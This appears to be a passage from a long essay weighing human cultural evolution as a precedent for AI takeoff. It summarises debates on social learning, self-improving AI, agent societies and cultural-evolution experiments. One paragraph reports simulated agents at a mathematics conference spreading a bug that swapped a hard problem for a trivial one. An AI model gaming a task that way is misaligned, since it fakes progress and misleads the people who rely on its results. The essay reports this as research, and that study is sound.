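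Pope answered that these channels were already full. If a species can pass on at most 100 units of learning, its thousandth generation starts with the same 100 units as its tenth. Each generation benefits from earlier learning, but the benefit does not grow. Human culture differs because the amount it passes on keeps growing. Kulveit replied that animals were probably limited by the resources that passing on learning takes rather than by capacity, because imitation could have carried more than they used. Neither measured how much animals actually pass on, and the disagreement depends largely on that.

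Kulveit's alternative starts from the idea of a replicator, which is anything that gets copies of itself made, such as a gene or a habit that people pick up from one another. Whether a replicator spreads depends on how many new copies each existing copy produces. If each person with a habit passes it to 0.9 others on average, 100 people with the habit will become about 12 after twenty rounds. If each passes it to 1.1 others, the 100 will become about 670. A small change in people or their circumstances could have pushed this average above one for culture, much as a little extra uranium can start a chain reaction. Culture would then have become a second evolutionary search, running on many brains at once and faster than genetic evolution, that found fire, symbols and trade.

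A thought experiment by Kulveit shows how different this is from Pope's story. In a fantasy world, anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises reproductive fitness by 50 percent. The string holds only as much information as sixteen typed characters, so any ape that can imitate has ample capacity for it. But a nearly correct string has no effect, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so nothing happens until somebody stumbles on the right one. After that, if parents always teach their children, the spell could spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations, or roughly five centuries. A forecaster who tracked how much the apes could pass on would have had no warning.

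Real skills are seldom useless when only partly learned. A badly struck stone still cuts a little, and a cook who follows most of the steps for cassava is better off than one who follows none. Language may come closer to the thought experiment, because a word is useless until someone else knows it too. Kulveit compares it to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, so that the same wire suddenly carries far more. Captive apes have learned some signs, and Kulveit thinks that if someone taught signing to a wild group, the group might keep using it and gain an advantage. Evidence of how suddenly human culture began has to come from the archaeological record, which is thin for that period.

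Kulveit also warns that a trait that distinguishes us from chimpanzees today may be a product of culture and not what started it, since humans have spent some ten thousand generations adapting to culture. Chihuahuas differ from wolves in their loyalty to people, but that doesn't mean wolves had a large unused stock of loyalty. This weakens the inference from the 2007 experiment with children and apes, because the children's great advantage in social learning, though real, may have evolved after culture had begun.

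If we do not know whether culture began with more capacity, a lucky idea or something else, we cannot use the human case to rule out a similar step for AI. Kulveit thinks that, if anything, human history makes a jump more likely, because a new kind of search found several large sources of advantage fairly quickly. That is weak support for a jump, but it removes some of the reassurance that Pope took from the same history.

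### A better learner in a world full of knowledge

AI might also repeat the leap if someone invents a much better learning algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

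Byrnes concludes from this that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI with the right algorithm, using about a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He therefore expects a sudden takeoff even if the AI never improves its own design.

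Byrnes's essay is not about culture, but others who expect a new kind of AI have connected the two. People with modern brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built cities, partly because they had so little to learn from. A new kind of AI would start with our libraries and could skip the centuries of accumulation. The cultural explanation of human success is then a reason to expect a leap, because the more of our ability comes from culture, the more a better learner could pick up almost at once.

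The size of this overhang depends on how much of the written record current models fail to use. A rough comparison suggests that they learn inefficiently. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2 billion words in fifty years, while developers train leading models on trillions. People also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the difference is still large. Each improvement in language models shrinks the overhang, though. Models in 2026 get much more out of the same writing than their predecessors did, which leaves less for a new algorithm to gain.

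Some of the record may also be harder to use than it looks. One comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* compares learning from unedited notes to giving a middle schooler the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists turn such notes into papers, then reviews, then textbooks, and each stage makes the material easier to learn. A very good learner might manage without the textbooks, but nobody has shown that one can.

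The cortex is also weaker evidence than it seems that an algorithm can figure out new skills unaided. Byrnes says that a person who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out, and that an AI with a similar algorithm could too. In practice, people learn design from teachers, colleagues and existing products. Strain's men in Panama had the same brain design and could not replace a fishhook. Byrnes's claim that one brain design can learn almost any trade is better supported, and that ability would still matter a great deal in an AI that could read everything in a short time.

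The obvious objection is that, given the money in AI, someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but mentions a few, such as wheels on suitcases, and compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a great deal of work to discover, and Byrnes thinks the same may be true of the algorithm. Byrnes also expects language models to be only a research tool in the search, like a search engine. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this. AI systems that can prove what mathematicians could not may well help find better learning methods, and a new algorithm would then appear when progress was already fast.

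Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version usually comes first should hold here as well, but it may not give much warning, because the interval between the two versions can be very short. *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse version of us and appeared about 2 million years ago, in the last 1/1,900 of the history of life. The same fraction of the seventy years since AI became a field of research is about two weeks. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in AI, because developers can test and fund a half-working idea, while evolution cannot.

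### Would AI gain anything by sharing?

Shah's main objection to the 2019 argument was that evolution needed social learning only because brains use a lot of energy and lives are short. A computer program doesn't have to age or die. If the cost of an AI grows in proportion to its size, putting all the learning into one system may be cheaper than spreading it over many.

Suppose a group needs 100 units of knowledge, and each takes one unit of learning ability to discover. If the cost of a brain grows with the square of its ability, as in the simulation, one animal that discovers everything has a brain that costs 100², or 10,000. A hundred animals that each discover one unit have brains that cost 100 in total. If each also has one extra unit of ability for copying the others, each brain costs 2², or 4, and the total is 400. If cost is linear, however, the single learner's brain costs 100, and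 dividing the work saves nothing.

| | Cost grows with the square | Cost grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| One learner discovers 100 units | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 learners discover one unit each | 100 | 100 |
| The same 100, each able to copy | 400 | 200 |

Shah thinks AI costs follow the right-hand column. Copying human knowledge would still be useful, and Shah expects AI to do it in practice, but copying takes an AI only to about what people already know. To go further, it must discover things for itself, and one large learner is the cheapest way to do that.

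The calculation leaves out storage. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, an animal can never know more than its brain can hold, so a brain of size 2 cannot take in all 100 discoveries, however well it copies. If every member had to know everything, each would need a brain of size 100 and the group's total cost would be a million. The sharing shown in the table therefore works only if members specialize or can look things up. Human groups do both, and AI systems need very few resources to look things up.

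The 2019 contributor replied that social learning would be much more useful if AI development ran into hardware limits. Shah answered that scarce hardware makes every unit of learning more expensive without changing the shape of the curve. If each unit costs ten times as much, the single learner costs 1,000 and so do the hundred separate ones. Shah's answer holds for a higher price but not for a limit on size. If no system can hold more than 10 units, nobody can build the single learner at any price, and only a group that shares what it learns can reach 100.

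### Costs and memory in 2026

Language models do not fit neatly into either column. The computing needed to train one is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so doubling either one doubles the computing, as Shah assumed. But developers usually increase both together, since a larger model needs more text to make good use of its size, and doubling both quadruples the computing.

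Even so, AI training can combine learning in a way that brains cannot. Thousands of processors can work through different data and pool the results in one set of parameters, which a developer can then copy as often as it likes. The developer can also train a single successor on the experience of a hundred copies, whereas people have to teach one another what they learn. Shah's argument for one large learner holds up well for knowledge that ends up in the parameters.

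Memory during a task is closer to the case of the animals. A model keeps the text it is working on in a *context window*, and in the standard design it compares each new piece of text with every earlier piece. Working through a million pieces takes about 500 billion comparisons. Ten copies that take 100,000 pieces each need only 50 billion together, if short summaries are enough to combine their work. The total reduction is smaller, because comparisons are only part of the computation and developers have found ways to skip many of them. The window also has a maximum size, so a job that does not fit has to be split up or passed along in notes.

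Kulveit complained in 2023 that anything new you explain to GPT-4 is lost when you open a new chat. Developers can now have a model save notes for later sessions, which helps, but the model has to reread them each time, and they take up limited space in its context window. A method that reliably turned each day's discoveries into parameter changes would remove this limit for every copy at once. It is probably the closest parallel in present AI to what Pope thinks happened to our ancestors, when what individuals learned began to outlast them.

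## The view that AI will grow as a society of learners

Shah's argument implies that one large system will do most of the learning, because that is the most efficient arrangement. Other researchers expect AI to improve as human knowledge has, through many learners who build on one another's work. A forecaster who agrees with them has to ask how capable each AI system is, how fast the population of systems can grow, and how well the systems share what they find.

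### Larger groups and larger minds

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a *Science* essay by three members of a Google research team, argues that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a larger social unit that could solve problems as a whole, and that none came from better individual brains. The three expect the next explosion to create such a unit too, rather than a single machine mind that improves itself until it leaves everyone behind.

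Their examples start with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then created the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of the accumulated knowledge into institutions, which could coordinate people beyond any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, and the authors call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe.

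Agüera y Arcas applies the same idea to human origins. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he thinks human brains began to grow once people banded together into societies, which he counts as a major evolutionary transition. Biologists use that term for events in which separate units, such as single cells, come to live and reproduce as parts of a larger one.

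The primate example fits the claim badly. The abstract of his Berkman Klein Center talk, *What Is Intelligence?*, links intelligence explosions to the relationship between troop size and brain size in highly social animals. If brains grew along with groups, individual hardware improved, as it did in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues. The later examples fit better. Henrich told Patel that human brains have been shrinking for about 10,000 years, a period that includes the invention of writing and the first cities. He suspects that people who specialize each need less brain, as ants do in species with specialized castes.

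Evans and colleagues see a society even inside a single AI model. Two of them worked on a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models often wrote this working as a conversation in which different voices argued, questioned and checked one another. When the researchers amplified this style, the models did better on hard problems. Models also began to use it more when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for a society, because all the voices come from one set of parameters. Shah's single large learner could hold the same internal debate.

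The case for this view is stronger with separate agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem can start copies of itself, give each a part and combine the results, and any copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to work alongside hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions, or more than a hundred per person. They compare this to the growth of a city.

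Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, had already explained why one learner might not be enough. A system that learns from a fixed body of data can find only what the data contain. A system that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, still could not have predicted its result. A system that acts in the world makes its own data, but in a small world it soon settles into a routine and sees nothing new. Other learners prevent this by continually changing the world. A program that learns a game by playing against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, whereas a beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn nothing.

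They also describe ways in which a society can stop learning. When inventing takes a lot of time or effort, imitators outcompete inventors until there is little new left to copy. In earlier major transitions, the parts of the larger unit usually became simpler, partly because clever parts are hard to control. Human culture is unusual because it has not merged people into a single organism. People still move freely among overlapping groups, which probably helps because they carry ideas between them.

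### Three ways for AI to improve itself

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), separates the social route from others. It discusses how AI could go from the level of a median person to superintelligence, which it describes as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI, which then helps even more. The report distinguishes three mechanisms and matches each to a way in which humans became more capable.

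The genetic mechanism changes the design of the learner. A person's design is in their genes, while an AI's consists of its code, training methods and chips. A better design gets more ability out of the same data and computing power.

The memetic mechanism is the one that works like human culture. An AI may produce a proof, a software tool, a scientific paper or a set of notes that saves thinking later. Other systems can use it, and the next model can train on it. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed fixed. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its first guess, then trained on what it found. Better first guesses improved its next searches, until it played chess, shogi and Go better than any person.

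The cooperative mechanism is division of labor. Specialists get the same work done with fewer resources, and the group can use the savings to support more members and narrower specialties. Genewein and colleagues illustrate how this differs from culture with the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many physics books he had.

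Culture and cooperation account for most of the recent growth in human abilities because genes change so slowly. Pope's estimate that culture runs 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution largely reflects that slowness. But developers, and increasingly AI systems themselves, can quickly rewrite any part of an AI's design, so Genewein and colleagues think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. They are unsure how much cooperation will matter. Today's AI "specialists" are often general models with different instructions, and groups of them gain mostly by working in parallel.

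If they are right about design, human culture is a weaker reference class. It is a good precedent for learners who reuse one another's results, but, as Pope already allowed, it is no guide to how fast learners could improve by redesigning themselves.

### Copying without teaching

In the 2025 interview, Patel asked Henrich whether the theory of the collective brain implies a sharp break once AI can do anything a person can do on a computer. If progress depends on how many learners there are and how well they are connected, such systems would seem to have the advantage. People have to teach each generation from the beginning. Henrich reports that male hunters in foraging societies can't yet feed themselves at 18 and, though they reach their physical peak in their early twenties, hunt best between 36 and 40. A developer could take only minutes to copy an AI with twenty years of experience.

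AI systems could also share knowledge in bulk without putting it into words, and their numbers could grow as far as computing power allowed. Patel said that, compared with them, we would be like the people of Tasmania, who spent thousands of years cut off from the mainland.

Patel extended the argument to organizations. Nobody knows exactly how to copy a company as effective as SpaceX, and a company's culture often fades as people leave. If every employee were an AI, the owner could save the whole company and run a thousand copies of it on a thousand hardware problems. The owner could also compare its results with those of a team that had a different culture.

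Genewein and colleagues agree that AI's cultural evolution could eventually be much faster than ours, for similar reasons. The change could still be continuous. They cite an estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. Suppose AI first matches a good researcher when there is enough computing power for 1,000 copies. A year later there would be enough for 25,000, and after three years for more than 15 million. No human population has grown that fast, but forecasters could predict the growth from the trend in computing.

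A sharp break would also require AI to become a full replacement for people more or less at once. If it reaches that level one kind of task at a time, the useful population will grow the same way. But a single missing ability, such as a reliable way to keep what they learn, might be holding AI systems back in most jobs. If so, adding that ability could create a large workforce very quickly. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the machines that trained it could run a great many copies as soon as it was ready.

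### What perfect copying would lose

Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions about it. His doubts were mostly about where new ideas would come from. Many innovations began as mistakes, when somebody miscopied a technique and got something better. Once a technique is good, nearly every change makes it worse, so people have little reason to experiment, whereas errors produce variants that nobody would have tried on purpose.

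Chance meetings matter too. Henrich described a study of Silicon Valley that used phone data to show that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Economic crises, bad weather, wars and pandemics also bring new information into human societies by forcing people to change what they do. He worried that a population of AI systems might be too uniform and too sheltered for any of this to happen. He also warned against copying a successful culture too faithfully, since it may not work a decade later when conditions have changed.

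AI systems can combine accurate copying with useful error. A programmer can add random variation at any rate, and an AI population can keep an exact backup of the original while its members try out changes. People have no such protection, so if everyone in a village copies a recipe slightly wrong, the village may lose the recipe. For people, accurate copying and useful error work against each other, and in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, culture took off only when copying was very accurate.

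Diversity is harder to supply. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1 percent chance of finding some improvement. If they think independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If they are copies with the same blind spots, they all succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 1 percent. If the copies amount to ten independent points of view, the chance is about 10 percent. Real copies can be given different data and instructions, so they need not be identical, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a uniform group of models can gain from working together.

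New variants also help only if there is a way to tell which are better. Henrich thinks cultural evolution can select for even tiny advantages, but that this might take a thousand years. Some of its most important products were institutions. He argues that one branch of Christianity turned European families into small, monogamous households, with large effects on society, and he isn't sure an AI would have thought of that. Patel's thousand companies face a similar delay. The owner could copy them in an afternoon, but no one would know which team was best until the rockets flew.

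Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. AlphaZero could improve quickly because every game had a clear result. AI has also progressed quickly in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof. But few other goals have a test that is both fast and reliable.

### Library catalogs or learners?

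Patel and Henrich both assumed that AI systems would be learners in their own right. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that today's large models are not. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what others have worked out. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. The model compresses those letters much as a price compresses what buyers and sellers know about a product, which is useful but loses detail.

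In their account, an intelligent agent acts in a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. Cultural technologies depend on people who can do this, because "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation."

Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), saying that fearing language models will turn into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogs going feral. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun: intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a culture has stored. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it, and a model can likewise give its users stored intellect without being intelligent itself.

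James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the 2026 essay. Both treat large models as a compressed form of human culture, and the earlier paper suggests building "society-like" groups of models that debate one another. For takeoff, the important disagreement is whether knowledge can grow without people adding to it. If models only give people better access to what is already known, the closest precedent is the printing press, after which the number of books grew more than twice as fast. AI might then bring a large and lasting increase in the speed of progress, but the pace would still depend on human inventors.

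The results of 2026 count heavily against that limit. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI work, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Both results came with computer-checked proofs, and nobody had written either one down for a model to retrieve. These results don't show that models have goals of their own, but members of a society of learners only have to add something new that others can use.

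### When a crowd gets things wrong

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme replies to Evans and colleagues that groups can be stupid as well as intelligent. Science already gets less for its efforts than it used to, and Holme takes this as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. Perhaps collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity until now, and the two have come into balance. In that case, neither people nor the AI agents that learned from them would get much further. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, and would prefer that people stop arguing from analogies with human society, since AI may soon develop in ways that have little to do with it.

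After the proofs of 2026, it is hard to believe that AI will stall at the present level of knowledge, at least in mathematics. Still, research does face diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, which is growth of roughly 7 percent a year over about four decades. They put the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, the world could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, though the extra researchers would not make experiments run faster.

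More computing power won't cure collective stupidity, because agents can copy bad ideas as easily as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly even though some agents protested. The pattern of connections among agents may matter more than their number. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, a 2026 paper, argues that collective behavior can fail to emerge even in a huge network if the network is poorly structured.

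### How sudden would it be?

Evans and colleagues say where they expect the next gains to come from, but not how fast. Their word "explosion" covers very different speeds, since primate brains and groups grew over millions of years and writing and bureaucracy developed over thousands. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with Agüera y Arcas, Bratton describes rising complexity as a series of phase transitions that keep what came before. This could describe the shape of a takeoff, since steadily warming water turns to steam abruptly, but to forecast a transition in AI, they would have to say what corresponds to temperature and where the boiling point is. Comparing AI to a city doesn't tell us the speed either, because cities grow slowly, as people are born or move there, while the number of AI agents depends on chips and software.

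In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies let people solve problems together on a new scale. They see AI as another stage in that long and messy process. They expect continued rapid change rather than one sudden break, but their forecast depends on their view that models are tools.

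Genewein and colleagues come closest to a forecast for AI systems that do learn from one another. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before it reaches human ability or to move from human ability to a weak form of superintelligence "relatively smoothly". The exception is an explosion of self-improvement, which they can't rule out and which could involve any of their three mechanisms.

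The social view is therefore mainly a prediction about where growth will happen. It allows for smooth growth if the number of agents rises steadily and they gradually get better at sharing, and for a jump if sharing improves all at once. Even a big jump might look small against the trend. Suppose the output of a society of agents is proportional to their number and to the share of their discoveries that others can use. If one invention raised that share from 1 percent to 50 percent, output would immediately rise fiftyfold. With the number of agents growing 25-fold a year, that growth alone would produce the same gain in less than 15 months. By the AI Impacts measure, the jump would be a smaller discontinuity than the one in chess programs in 2007.

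## Does culture search blindly or by design?

Pope sees culture mainly as a store that keeps a fraction of what individual brains learn, while Kulveit thinks culture itself searches and finds things no single brain was looking for. The difference matters for takeoff because people who can foresee which changes will work should make steadier progress than people who depend on luck.

### What "blind" means

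In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*. People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, try them out, and keep the ones that do, much as natural selection keeps useful mutations. Campbell thought such a process lay behind "all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in *Without Miracles*).

Inventors and scientists don't guess at random, as critics of the blind-search view have long pointed out. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives the usual reply. On this view, people with a practical problem do have expectations about what will work, but those expectations come from the successes and failures they remember from earlier blind trial and error.

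Much of the disagreement is about what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, which isn't true even of genes, since some mutations are far more common than others. It is undirected if a variant's usefulness doesn't affect its chance of arising, which is what biologists mean by blind. It is unjustified if whoever produces the variant doesn't know beforehand whether it will be worthwhile, which is how Campbell explained "blind" in 1974.

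Suppose a potter's jars keep cracking, and exactly one of twenty possible changes to the method would fix them. A potter who picks a change at random has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the right one first. A potter who correctly suspects the kiln's heat may have only four changes to consider, and so a 1 in 4 chance. A potter who fully understands the cracking makes the right change at once. By the biologists' definition only the random potter is blind, but by Campbell's later definition the one who suspects the kiln is blind too. Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' definition and concludes that creative thinking is guided. But Kronfeldner adds that both camps accept the same facts, which makes the debate "much ado about almost nothing".

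Most human invention falls somewhere between a potter who makes changes at random and one who already knows which change will work. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the claim that cultural variation is blind and the claim that culture cannot evolve because people direct it. For a forecaster, the chance that a potter's change is an improvement matters more than whether the search is called blind or directed.

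### Changing a skill and choosing whom to copy

Foresight can shape culture in two ways. In models from 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson distinguished *guided variation*, in which learners change a skill in a way they expect to improve it and pass on the changed version, from *selective copying*, in which they choose whom or what to copy but don't change the skill. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that selective copying, like natural selection, requires variation. If everyone in a village makes the same bow, there is no better bow to copy, but guided variation still works because each maker can change their own.

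The balance differs from one part of culture to another. Parents usually pick a baby's name from those already in use and leave it unchanged, so names become more or less common mainly through selection. People who retell Cinderella rebuild it around memorable parts, such as the pumpkin coach, rather than reciting it word for word. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat these as two ends of a continuum and leave it to evidence to settle where each case falls.

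The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised for any system in which things pass on their traits, separates the two influences:

change in mean skill = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a person's skill, *w* is the number of learners who copy that person, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the average difference between the learners' skill and that of the person they copied. Cov is covariance, which is positive when more skilled people attract more learners, and E is the average over everyone whom learners could have copied. The covariance term captures selective copying, while the other term captures changes to a skill as it passes between people, including deliberate improvements and mistakes.

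Three bow makers have skills of 8, 10 and 12, a mean of 10. Nobody copies the weakest, one learner copies the middle one, and two copy the best, so *w̄* is 1. The covariance is (0 × 8 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 12)/3 − 1 × 10, or 1.33. If the learners copy perfectly, their mean skill is 11.33. If each also makes changes that add 0.5, net of copying errors, the other term is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5, and the mean rises by 1.83. Selective copying accounts for nearly three quarters of that gain. If the next learners all copy the best maker and end up equally skilled, the covariance becomes zero, and after that only changes to the skill itself can raise the mean.

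Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses the Price equation to warn against inferring selection from every improvement. In genetics the transmission term is normally about zero, because DNA copies faithfully and mutations arise regardless of their usefulness, so a trait that keeps improving is good evidence of selection. In culture the term is rarely zero, because people forget, simplify and improve things as they learn them.

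Nettle ran three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five older singers. Songs grew steadily simpler in all three, but for different reasons. In the first, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In the third, the most elaborate singers attracted the most learners, but the learners forgot so many of the difficult parts that the songs became simpler anyway. The three curves of song complexity look almost identical. Similarly, someone who knows only that a tool improved over the centuries can't tell whether people chose better tools to copy or made better ones.

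Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, goes further and argues that cultural selection is not needed to explain why practices become well adapted, though it can form part of a hybrid explanation that gives human agency an important role. Selection and agency can also be hard to tell apart in real cases. Olivier Morin, in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, recalls a study of how portraits came to show more sitters looking straight at the viewer. The portraits fit two explanations. Painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, or they may have adopted their elders' style and increased the direct gaze themselves.

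Pope calculates how much of each brain's learning reaches the next generation, which corresponds to the transmission term. The habits and ideas Kulveit describes, which spread when each holder passes them to more than one other person, belong mostly to the covariance term. Neither uses the equation, and the match is loose because choosing a good teacher also takes individual judgment. But the equation turns their disagreement into a question of how much each term contributes, which experiments can address.

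### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues ran such an experiment in Lille and published it in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Only two things affected the speed. The wheel spins more easily when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when its heavy side begins high up.

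The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next person did. Afterwards each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the average wheel speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in the chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the improvement possible after the first student. Scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47, so the students at the end of the chain seemed to understand the wheels no better than those at the start.

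Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they mostly built wheels that fitted the theory. With two factors, the gain and the loss cancel out. A real bow has many more factors, and a confidently held but incomplete theory about one of them could do more harm.

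A team in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed because every question offered "no difference" as an answer, and that answer was always wrong. A student who assumed that the three answers came up equally often might choose it about a third of the time and lose three points out of ten, whatever they understood. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. The result held in a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, in which people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

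Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. The wheels got faster again, and the theories that participants wrote improved over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the original prediction test, without the "no difference" option, were not related to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

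The claim that understanding did not grow now looks weak. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, still accepts it and says that accumulation requires only that people selectively copy successful solutions. A more modest claim has held up better: a design can be nearly optimal even when most of its makers have a wrong or incomplete idea of why it works.

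No version of the experiment shows that culture works by blind variation. In *Scientific American*'s "Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It", Morin said that "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques", citing the Lille students, who avoided arrangements that would have hurt both speed and acceleration. Derex's team agrees that intelligence plays a part.

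An earlier experiment gives some idea of how large a part foresight plays. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* compared people combining items into useful objects with computer programs that tried combinations at random. People working alone did twice as well as groups of these programs. On their first try, 60 people working alone came up with only 20 of the 209 possible combinations, and all 20 failed. Foresight narrowed the search considerably but didn't supply the answer. Groups of people, who could also copy one another, made objects too complex for anyone working alone to make in the same time.

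People can start developing a technology almost blindly and gain foresight as they go. Henrich notes that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, then used what they learned to build better ones.

### Tweaks and leaps

The wheel had a best arrangement, which the chains nearly reached within a few generations, but most technologies have no visible ceiling. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied a case closer to real engineering. Over 14 years the software company MathWorks held 19 week-long contests, each on a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time allowed, such as packing objects into bins or predicting how a protein folds. Once an entry was scored, anyone could see its code and build on it. The contests drew 47,967 entries, and on average a contest's best solution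 scored 40 times better than its first.

Entrants copied heavily. Only 3.8 percent of entries had at least half new lines, and most resembled the current leader. The researchers call a small change to the leading entry a *tweak* and an entry very unlike it a *leap*. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries and by 16 to one among those that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely to succeed. But the average successful leap improved the score about eleven times as much as the average successful tweak (0.0033 against 0.0003 on a scale common to all the contests). Leaps made up 6 percent of the successes and, by those averages, about 40 percent of the progress.

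These programmers understood code and changed it on purpose, yet about 94 percent of entries failed to beat the leader. Some entrants may have been testing an idea rather than trying to win, but that is still a high failure rate for a search that nobody would call random. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes an idea by how likely someone was to think of it, how useful it proves, and how much they knew about its usefulness in advance. It argues that the more creative an idea is, the less its creator knew in advance about how useful it would be, which suggests that the largest changes should do worst. The contests fit this argument. Among entries that took the lead, those least like the previous leader tended to bring the largest gains, but among the rest, the least similar scored worst.

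The contests also suggest that culture searches for solutions as well as storing them. A typical entrant took code directly from about three earlier entries, but those entries had also borrowed, so the lines in a successful entry came from 19 different people on average. No entrant had set out to combine the work of 19 people, so some of the searching happened through copying. Copying also reduced variety. As everyone refined the same solution, the number of distinct lines in circulation fell, and entrants could pass over a promising new approach simply because its first version performed worse than the refined leading entry. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe the same problem in the history of the car. Electric cars made up more than a third of American production in 1900, but after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, they largely disappeared for a century.

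### When a language model proposes the changes

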